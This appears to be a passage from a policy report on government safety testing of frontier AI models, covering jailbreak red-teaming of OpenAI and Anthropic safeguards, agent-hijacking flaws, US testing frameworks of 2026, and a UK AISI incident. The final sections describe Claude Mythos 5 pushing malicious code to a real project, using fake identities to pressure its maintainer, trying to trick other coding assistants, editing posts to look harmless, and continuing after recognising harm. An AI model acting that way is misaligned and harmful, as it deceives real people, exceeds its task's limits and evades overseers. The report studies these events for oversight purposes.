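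Switching off one safeguard also lets testers find weaknesses in another that the first would hide. OpenAI's own figures illustrate this. On a set of especially hard prompts, ChatGPT Agent's training alone failed to produce a safe answer 12.1% of the time. On a different set of hard examples, the monitor missed 16.2% of the dangerous content. If the two layers failed independently, about 2% of attacks would get past both (0.121 × 0.162). A tester who tried 50 attacks on the whole system would have a 37% chance of seeing them all fail, and might conclude that the monitor was sound. With the model's refusals removed, about eight of the 50 would get past the monitor.

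The real numbers would differ because OpenAI deliberately included jailbreaks that an earlier monitor had missed, and because an attack that gets past one layer may be more or less likely than average to get past the other. Still, a strong outer layer can hide a weak inner one, and the weakness matters once someone finds a way through the outer layer.

Testers also need to test the parts together. AISI found faults in OpenAI's product configuration that let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation. Testing only the filter would have missed these faults, because the content never reached it.

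### Finding and repairing weaknesses

OpenAI and AISI worked in a loop. AISI attacked a prototype and reported what got through, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and AISI attacked again.

AISI and CAISI began with o3, an older model, and an earlier set of safeguards. Over four rounds, they found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI credits both institutes with finding the attacks but praises only AISI's investigations, so CAISI's share is unclear. When OpenAI published the system card, it considered all seven attacks fixed, but the institutes had not finished checking the fixes. OpenAI planned to send the updated system back to them for more testing.

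AISI found several jailbreaks that overcame GPT-5's trained refusals without making its answers worse. The monitor flagged the results of most of them, but one got past every layer of safeguards, and OpenAI was still fixing that weakness when it published the system card. OpenAI argued that anyone developing such an attack on the public service would have set off many warnings and eventually lost their account.

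This argument is reasonable for the person who develops the attack but weaker for anyone who gets a finished attack from someone else, since they can skip the failed attempts that set off the warnings. Largely for this reason, Anthropic considered a publicly available universal jailbreak the most likely route to serious misuse.

By September, OpenAI counted more than a dozen detailed reports from AISI. Some led OpenAI to change the product's code, some to change how it enforced its rules, and others to train its filters further. OpenAI also reports that AISI thought the safeguards became substantially stronger. Towards the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack and set off many warnings while doing so. These difficulties are better evidence of progress than the number of fixes, since a system with many flaws would also need many fixes.

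The GPT-5 card also describes attacks by people with less inside information:

- FAR.AI, a private research organisation, spent 80 hours on the model through the API. It found partial weaknesses and one possible way past the monitor, but that attack badly damaged the quality of the answers.
- Nineteen biologists spent about 380 hours and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. OpenAI judged that three contained practically useful information, and that the monitor would have blocked those three.
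- Participants on a public platform run by the company Gray Swan made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 high-quality reports. OpenAI checked 60, and concluded that the monitor would have blocked 58 and that the other two were grading errors.

AISI is the only tester on record as having found a jailbreak that got past every layer of safeguards without making the model's answers worse. Its inside access may have helped, but AISI also had months instead of days and a team that specialises in this work, so the comparison can't separate the effects. OpenAI thinks the access mattered, and writes that AISI found failures that would be much harder for a malicious user to discover.

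CAISI's best-documented finding was a pair of new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, apparently discovered after the product's release. At first CAISI thought attackers could not exploit them, but it then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, it would have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

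The flaws were in the product around the model, so testers didn't need a helpful-only model to find them. They mainly needed a team that understood both ordinary hacking and AI.

Anthropic lists five kinds of finding but gives no total:

| What the government testers found | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| Hidden instructions and false annotations that misled the filters | Patched the weaknesses |
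| A universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges in a form the filters missed | Redesigned the structure of the safeguards |
| Requests disguised with ciphers and substituted characters | Improved detection of disguised content |
| Universal jailbreaks tailored to Anthropic's defences, which hid harmful text inside harmless-looking material | Made targeted changes to the filters |
| An automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one | Was still using the result to improve its safeguards in September |

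The testers found some of these weaknesses before release and some afterwards. In its May safeguards report, Anthropic estimated that it could often adjust a filter in one to ten days, but that adding a new defence or changing the design would take weeks to months. If a tester finds a design fault a week before launch, the developer therefore probably can't repair it properly without postponing the launch.

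Quick repairs can work well. Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming and divided them by date. It had language models write variations on the older attacks, and trained a filter on those variations. The success rate of the newer attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new filter took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, although deploying it could take days. The repair also raised the share of harmless material blocked on one set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

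Anthropic expected some jailbreaks to succeed. It predicted that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. By that standard, a government that found a jailbreak would also have to show that jailbreaks were too easy to find, or kept working for too long, before it could conclude that the safeguards had failed.

### How long the safeguards held

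UK AISI reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. With these jailbreaks, the systems gave forbidden information almost as accurately as a model of similar ability without safeguards. This is less reassuring than the result of Anthropic's contest, in which the jailbroken answers were clearly poorer.

The effort needed to defeat safeguards had gone up, at least for some systems. AISI attacked the safeguards against biological misuse in two leading models released six months apart. An expert defeated the older model's safeguards in 10 minutes with a jailbreak that was already public. Defeating the newer model's safeguards took more than seven hours and a new jailbreak, roughly 40 times as much effort. AISI expected a novice to need far longer.

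The comparison covers only two models, which AISI doesn't name and which may come from different companies, so it can't establish a general rate of improvement. AISI measured how often the models complied with harmful requests, and it cautions that compliance doesn't show whether the information was accurate or whether a novice could use it. In describing the comparison, AISI doesn't say what the testers knew about the safeguards. If they had filter scores or a monitor's reasoning for the newer model, an equally skilled outsider would probably have needed more than seven hours.

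Progress was also very uneven. According to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this kind of testing, the latest models from different developers took from about 30 minutes to about five hours to jailbreak. A model with strong protection against biological misuse could be much easier to jailbreak on other subjects, and AISI found that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak. Models with public weights were especially hard to protect.

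More capable models weren't reliably better at resisting attacks. In a public attack contest, differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance. UK AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to how much effort a company puts into them. A government therefore can't assume that a developer's next model will be at least as well protected as its last.

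Anthropic's later results look better. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, describes a new version of the filters. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack got answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give. An attacker might still do real damage with seven good answers. The new filters refused only 0.05% of requests in ordinary use. These results don't contradict AISI's findings, which cover models released up to October 2025.

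Government tests of safeguards have since spread beyond these first projects. The system card for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5*, a 2026 model, has a section on UK AISI's tests of the model's safeguards against hacking. In May 2026, UK AISI also announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes safeguard testing.

### What the companies left out

In September, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a post about the institutes' tests of its products, and both posts present the work as a success. Reports of weaknesses that have been found and fixed reflect well on both the companies and the institutes. The GPT-5 system card reports that one jailbreak still beat every layer of the model's defences when the card came out, but OpenAI's post doesn't mention this.

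The institutes added very little to the companies' accounts at the time. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirmed that the institute had received in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of the safeguards, and referred readers to the companies' posts for the rest. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) did the same for the American side two weeks after the posts appeared. Both statements support the companies' claims about access but contain no independent findings.

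Neither company published how many government testers took part, how many hours they worked or how often their attacks succeeded before and after each repair. Anthropic didn't give the number of weaknesses or say how many remained open when it released a model. Neither post explains what would have happened if an institute had found a serious weakness that the company could not repair before launch.

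The companies also had a good deal of influence over what counted as a failure. AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse as OpenAI's policies defined it, and the early rounds used questions that OpenAI supplied. Anthropic gave its testers lists of prohibited requests and the criteria for judging answers. This makes results easier to compare and helps the company fix safeguards that don't block what they were meant to block. But a tester who works only from the company's list won't discover dangerous requests that the list omits.

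Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed account of an unrepaired jailbreak would help attackers. But the companies could still publish the number of testing hours or the number of weaknesses still open at release. AISI's December report is more independent, but it doesn't name the models, so readers can't use it to check either company's account. They can't tell, for example, whether the model that resisted jailbreaking for seven hours came from OpenAI, Anthropic or another developer.

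## The US agreements and the classified testing framework of 2026

Until May 2026 the American testing centre, CAISI, had announced agreements with only two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. On 5 May it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Four weeks later President Trump signed an executive order that created a second route for testing models before release. Other agencies lead this second route, and much of it is secret.

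### The agreements of May 2026

Under the agreements, CAISI can test models before release, assess them again afterward and do related research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other parts of government may join the tests, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes. The agreements also support testing in classified settings.

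NIST's statement is the clearest official confirmation that CAISI receives unsafeguarded versions of models. OpenAI's account of the 2025 tests mentioned such versions only for the British institute. NIST doesn't say which companies supply them or how much protection the companies remove, and its word "frequently" implies that some tests go ahead without them. It also doesn't mention fine-tuning, output probabilities, activations or weights, so the documented access is black-box.

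By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. NIST doesn't name the models. It's also unclear whether all the evaluations took place before release, because NIST gives the total right after describing tests done both before and after release.

The older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic remain in force in a new form. NIST says they were renegotiated to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that a spokesperson called them "ongoing" and said they reflected updated memoranda of understanding. Neither source explains which terms changed. OpenAI had already signed a new agreement by the time CAISI tested GPT-5 in 2025, and the spokesperson may have meant that agreement or a later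 one.

None of the text of the five agreements appears to be public. More information may once have been available, since a press release from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026) cites reports that CAISI removed documents about its testing agreements. Without the text, outsiders don't know how long CAISI may keep a model, whether a company can withhold a particular version or block publication, or what happens if CAISI finds something alarming.

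### Why testers want classified settings

Some test questions are themselves secret. British testers got around this in 2023 by asking about a harmless virus. That approach has no good equivalent for nuclear weapons, because testers need to know whether the model reveals particular classified facts.

American officials had tested a model in a classified setting before the May agreements. Axios reported in November 2024 that specialists from the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear arsenal, had been testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in a top-secret environment since April. They wanted to find out whether it would reveal information that could help someone build a nuclear weapon. In August 2025 Anthropic described a filter produced by the partnership, which separated worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in preliminary tests.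 Claude's own results in the secret tests are not publicly known.

In a classified setting, a model normally has to run on government-approved computers where the developer can't read the questions. This removes the worry that the developer could watch the tests, but it doesn't necessarily give testers deeper access. They might be able to ask the model anything and still not be allowed to fine-tune it or examine its activations.

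### What the June order provides for

The administration had favoured light regulation until Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, made officials reconsider in April. One of several arrangements they first discussed would have put the Pentagon in charge of safety tests for models that federal, state and local governments use, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026).

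On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 3 gave three bodies 60 days to set up a testing system: the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks. They had to consult the Commerce Department through the head of NIST. The order doesn't mention CAISI by name.

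The first task was to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.

The second was a voluntary framework for developers. A company that doesn't know where the threshold lies can ask the government whether its nearly finished model is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before passing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The aim is to let defenders prepare. Elsewhere in the order, Trump told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

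The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, which may come much earlier than the public release, although press reports often describe them as the period before public release. If partners had the model for six weeks before everyone else, the government would have received it about ten weeks before the public. The order leaves open whether officials could continue testing during those six weeks.

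Thirty days is also a maximum, so a company that gave the government three days would still comply with the order. The full period contains about 21 working days, which is just over Charnock and colleagues' minimum and far more than UK AISI had with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. By UK AISI's estimates, 30 days is enough for automated tests and manual follow-up, but the most thorough tier of testing would fit only in the 90-day window. But a model three months from release may be far from finished, and developers would be much less likely to volunteer for a delay that long.

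Access under the framework is subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These rules address a fear companies have expressed since 2024, that government testers would leak their secrets. Depending on their wording, the rules could also stop the government from publishing its findings.

| | CAISI's agreements | Framework under the June order |
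|---|---|---|
| Who leads | CAISI, in the Commerce Department | Treasury, NSA and CISA |
| Subject | National security risks, including hacking, biology and chemistry | Hacking ability |
| Which models | Those that developers supply under the agreements | Those above a classified threshold |
| Version of the model | Often with safeguards reduced or removed | Not stated in the order |
| Time | Not published | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
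| Obligation to take part | Voluntary | Voluntary |

The focus on hacking leaves a gap, because a model could give dangerous help with biology and still be too weak at hacking to count as covered. CAISI's agreements could fill the gap, but only if CAISI keeps the necessary staff and access. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Gizmodo relays.

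### How voluntary is it?

Section 3 ends with a provision that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. The section therefore can't be the legal basis for such a requirement, but it doesn't take away powers the government holds under other laws.

The government used one of those powers ten days later. On 12 June the Commerce Department required a licence for the public distribution of an Anthropic model under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Representative Liccardo's office about Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal think tank, described the measure as a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*,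 writes that it effectively took both models off the market. Forlini adds that the government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they became available again.

Developers deciding whether to join a voluntary test now have to consider what the government might do if they decline. The framework could therefore make testing a requirement for release in practice, even though the order doesn't make it one. The secret threshold adds to the pressure, because a company that skips the process can't be sure its model falls below the threshold.

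The evidence for this is only suggestive. OpenAI worked closely with the government before it released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model that month. But both companies already had agreements with CAISI, so they might have done the same without the June episode. More testing might not have spared Anthropic the ban, since Anthropic had an agreement too.

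Companies and legislators both wanted a clearer policy. In early August, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its policy on limiting access to advanced models, arguing that the existing approach created uncertainty for the industry and for national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026).

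### A framework for participants only

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework by the deadline. It would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

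The order makes the hacking benchmark classified, and Axios reports that the threshold is classified too. Constantin (2026) points out in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the framework itself is not classified, but an official told Axios that this didn't mean the White House would "broadcast" it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three people familiar with the discussions, who said there was no plan to publish the framework and that only participating companies would get the details.

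There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. If its tasks became public, they could end up in training data and inflate later scores. A developer could also train a model to score just below the threshold, and some tasks may be based on unfixed weaknesses in real systems. These reasons apply much less to the framework. Publishing how long the government keeps a model, which version it receives or how it protects trade secrets would not help anyone cheat or attack a computer.

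Forlini reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argues that the public can't judge the benchmarks or see which companies and organisations shaped the framework. Her second point is harder to answer, because the three companies that commented on the draft are among those whose models the government would test, while independent researchers couldn't read it.

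The secrecy affected allies too. In August it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a "trusted partner". The British government didn't answer Axios' questions about this, and within weeks the White House was asking companies to withhold models from British testers.

Hale (2026) reports in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that federal agencies were facing a lawsuit by early September, and that the campaign group Protect Democracy had criticized the framework. One allegation was that the administration could be using the framework to hide corruption, which is hard to prove or disprove while the framework is secret. CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, and no official version seems to have appeared since.

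### The end of CAISI's public reports

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they put the order into effect. The newspaper linked the instruction to growing concern that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Gizmodo, which relayed the report, added that CAISI was expected to keep testing and to share its results inside the government.

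Some test results did become public. On 17 July CAISI published NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), about a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. In a letter to the Commerce Department, Khanna (2026) quotes a finding from a joint British and American test of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. But in late November the GLM-5.2 assessment was still the newest evaluation on CAISI's page.

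Public reporting on American models is the main thing that has stopped, and CAISI had never done much of it. Its two detailed reports on pre-release tests of American models date from 2024, when it worked with the British institute. It seems never to have published most of the 40 or more evaluations it had completed by May. The June instruction turned this habit of publishing little into a rule and removed the chance that CAISI would publish more as its access improved.

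Objections came from both parties. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on 26 June. He supported a role for the NSA but asked the White House to let CAISI work alongside it and publish its research where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd argued that open results help other researchers build better tests, and that CAISI's work on the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe products.

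Ro Khanna, a Democrat, complained in August that CAISI was no longer publishing results on how Chinese models manipulate content. CAISI could withhold details that would help someone misuse a model and still report which version it tested, for how long, and whether the safeguards held.

### Money, leadership and the move towards the White House

CAISI does this work on $10 million a year. If it started counting its evaluations when it signed the first agreements in August 2024, it has completed about two a month. Its whole budget would provide roughly $400,000 for each, including staff, computing and outside experts. It also has other duties, such as helping to develop voluntary standards. A draft bill in Congress would have authorised $100 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, but attempts to add more money to a separate bill in June failed on a procedural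 rule.

CAISI's leadership has changed repeatedly. Axios reported that in April the administration appointed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director and removed him after four days. His replacement, Chris Fall, left after a few months. ABC News reports that Fall resigned, but Khanna's letter cites reports that the White House ousted him. Since then the head of NIST has also been CAISI's acting director.

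Control of CAISI has moved towards the White House. Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage it, according to a report by The Information that Reuters relayed on 12 October. Under the plan in the report, three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to the two men. A White House official said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the change. In November, ABC News cited two former officials as saying that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

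The arrangement worries critics because the White House both promotes American AI companies and decides whether to restrict their products. A damaging test result could embarrass a company it favours, while a mild one could undercut a restriction the president wants. Critics quoted by ABC News fear that officials might alter or tone down findings to please the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, hopes for nonpartisan experts instead.

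Others argue that the move closer to the president could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. The argument about prominence has some merit. CAISI has no power of its own to stop a release, while the June export controls took two models off the market within days. Testers whose findings go directly to the people who make such decisions may have more effect than testers in a small unit of the Commerce Department. The case for more money is weaker, since CAISI's budget was still $10 million in November, about seven months after Kratsios and Cairncross reportedly became involved.

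No altered finding appears to have come to light, but so little has been published that one would probably go unnoticed. The end of public reports is therefore more serious than the change in reporting lines. A testing body close to political leaders can still earn trust if outsiders can read its methods and results and compare them with other tests. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, an October paper from the Federation of American Scientists, similarly argues that people shouldn't have to accept high-stakes AI results on "institutional faith" alone.

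The newest commitments rely on private auditors. In September the administration agreed to a voluntary safety accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, and on 3 December it published the first deadlines. By 31 December each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January. The accord sets no date for the auditors to finish, and none of the deadlines covers which version of a model they will be able to test.

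## Claude Mythos at the UK institute: the April 2026 test and the July incident

While American test results were disappearing from public view, Britain's AISI kept publishing its own. In April 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability had alarmed the Trump administration, and published scores within a week of the model's announcement. In July it tested a successor, Claude Mythos 5, with internet access and with the safeguards against hacking turned off, and the model attacked a real software project.

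### The April test

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave it only to selected organisations. AISI was reportedly the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, which the law firm Stephenson Harwood describes as early access. AISI published its results on 13 April, six days after the announcement. Even its lightest round of testing takes at least a week to finish and write up, so AISI probably received the model before the announcement.

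AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* contains detailed scores but no terms of access, such as how long AISI had the model or whether the safeguards were on. AISI later described switching off developers' hacking filters as standard in its cyber tests, so the filters were probably off in April too.

Some of the tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. On expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. A harder test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step takeover of a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

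The simulated network had no defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. So AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, but couldn't say whether it could attack well-defended ones. The scores could also be too low, because each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens and the model was still improving when it reached that limit.

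Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems. It got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so AISI learned little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. A month later AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that it solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten, up from three. The improvement on The Last Ones could easily be luck, since two equally able models would produce a gap that large in the newer one's favour nearly one time in five. The Cooling Tower result is firmer evidence of improvement because no model had solved it before.

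### What happened in July

Anthropic had launched Mythos 5 in June, so the July test was not a pre-deployment evaluation. AISI was comparing a new simulated network with an older one. According to its *Incident Report*, it did 122 runs on the two networks with seven models, including 43 with Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI gave the models open internet access so they could fetch tools as a human attacker would, and it switched off the developers' hacking filters.

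In ten of the 122 runs, a model acted against real people or organisations that had nothing to do with the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two in a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. It stresses that the overwhelming majority of runs went as intended. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports a higher rate for Mythos 5 alone, nine of 43 runs, or about one in five.

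In the most serious case, Mythos 5 treated an unrelated public software project as a way into the simulated network. It submitted a malicious code change and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. It also tried to trick other people's AI coding assistants into running harmful instructions. When somebody publicly questioned the change, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reported that Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

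One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. The runs were therefore not fully independent, and the nine runs that went outside the test may not represent nine separate decisions to do so.

The activity began on 25 July, but AISI discovered it only on 28 July, when its security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, an anonymity network. They stopped every run within about an hour. Until then nobody had been monitoring the evaluation as it ran.

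AISI had connected Mythos 5's test environment to the internet, so the model didn't break out of a sealed environment. AISI also hadn't told it to leave outsiders alone, and the blogger Simon Willison found the result "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. AISI accepts part of the blame because errors in some of its prompts led the model to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the rules. Those errors can't be the full explanation, because in other runs the model had the instructions it needed and still went outside.

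AISI also admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and was too slow to reconsider. Its own measurements gave it reason to reconsider. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that hacking ability was doubling every eight months, shortened that estimate to 4.7 months in February, and then found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded the faster trend.

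AISI adds that the models were not commercially available in the configuration it tested. However, iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation, for defensive security work, without the safety classifiers built into Fable 5. Some companies may therefore have been using a version close to the one AISI tested.

### Replaying the attack

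Mythos 5 had referred to the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. AISI wanted to know whether this was an honest mistake, so Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the incident with altered information (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

Long tasks produce more text than a model can process at once, so the testing software periodically summarizes the work so far, and the model continues from the summary. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, or that the model was on the real internet. Then they let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with no internet connection, in Petri, the simulation tool from AISI's earlier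 sabotage tests.

Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. The researchers also asked it directly, at the same point in the task, about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise. After about four additions, it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope, so it continued the attack despite having enough information to recognise both problems.

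A direct order had much more effect than the facts. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it continued in only three of 25 runs. AISI could probably have prevented much of the July behaviour with one clear instruction. But a 12% failure rate is far too high for testers to rely on such an instruction, and with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%. The model might obey more reliably if the order were in the original prompt, where testers would normally put it.

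Other models showed the same mismatch between answers and actions. When the researchers asked whether an attack would harm real people, six of the seven models in their main comparison showed the mismatch. When they asked just whether the maintainer was real, it was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, all made by Anthropic.

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching whichever conclusion allowed it to finish the task. The argument it relied on most was that the project contained a file of instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant, which it treated as a sign that the maintainer was a planted AI agent, though many human programmers keep such a file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of bad argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

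That pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. The maintainer was real, so any argument that led the model to a wrong answer had to point towards simulation. Two other findings are harder to dismiss. Mythos 5 used bad arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, and it kept attacking when it could describe the attack as wrong.

The researchers then built 100 simulated hacking exercises to see whether the behaviour went beyond this one case. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

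| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | What complicates the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Little: its reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2% of runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | It usually concluded that its tool results were fabricated |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | It ran out of room for text in 153 runs, so the rate may be too low |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | It concluded that tool results were fabricated in 24% of runs |
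| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | More aware than Mythos 5 of being tested |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | More aware than Mythos 5 of being tested |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | More aware than Mythos 5 of being tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | It held back mainly because of practical obstacles |

The figure fell from 60% to almost nothing in Anthropic's newer models, but those models were also much better at recognising that somebody was testing their behaviour, and may have behaved well for that reason. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness explains the change. AISI says it can't tell which.

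AISI also had more access in this investigation than in the sabotage tests. It could read the full reasoning of OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's, and it ran all of them with their hacking filters off. It still lacked information about how the companies had trained the models, so Järviniemi and colleagues had only indirect evidence for their suspicion that training rewarded Mythos 5 for finishing tasks even when its reasoning was bad.

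### Suspension and return

After stopping the runs, AISI cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models and paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It notified GitHub, which hosted the software project, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind and alert the users the agents had contacted. It also contacted other affected parties. OpenAI writes that AISI informed it on 3 August, a day before the incident became public. AISI then searched about 40,000 older test transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews. It has also shared the incident transcripts with METR, an independent testing organisation, for outside review.

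AISI promised three changes before it would resume the riskiest tests: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring that can flag or block an action during a test, and a review of how it designs evaluations. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made all three and could resume most of its evaluation work, after a pause of about two months. According to Anthropic, open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

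Anthropic also suspended some testing, but because of other incidents, in which its models gained access to real outside systems during tests built by a private partner. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the partner's set-up told Claude it had no internet connection, but a configuration error had given it one. Reuters reported that Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models for several weeks and had resumed them by 31 August.

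AISI kept its access to models without their filters after the July incident. The October investigation included Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, although Anthropic had at first withheld Mythos 5.1 from British testers at the White House's request.

### Stricter conditions or deeper tests

One reading of the incident is that deeper access needs stricter conditions. A developer's filters protect outsiders as well as the developer, and when a tester switches them off, the tester's own containment has to protect those outsiders. Earlier terms of access dealt mostly with protecting the companies' and governments' secrets. The maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive was not party to any agreement between AISI and Anthropic, and was protected only by how AISI had set up its network.

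In its response, OpenAI said it would review how it handles testers' requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and what it expects from testers on isolation, monitoring, conditions for stopping a test and reporting incidents. The new terms could cover the same areas. Governments are writing similar advice. *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance from November 2026, covers tests with safeguards reduced or disabled and warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

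These conditions should depend on what the model can do during the test as well as on which version the tester receives. Mythos 5 could open accounts and contact strangers because it had software tools and an open connection, while a helpful-only model that answers chemistry questions in a closed chat window can't do either. Network controls also have an advantage over monitoring, because a blocked connection works regardless of the model's reasoning. In one of Anthropic's own incidents, a monitor would probably have missed the misconduct because the model's reasoning made it look acceptable.

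The other reading is that AISI found something it would have missed with weaker access. This is largely right about the safeguards, because the filters on a public model such as Fable 5 would probably have interrupted the hacking task long before any deception appeared in the model's reasoning. Without the written reasoning, AISI would also have had much less evidence about why Mythos 5 acted as it did.

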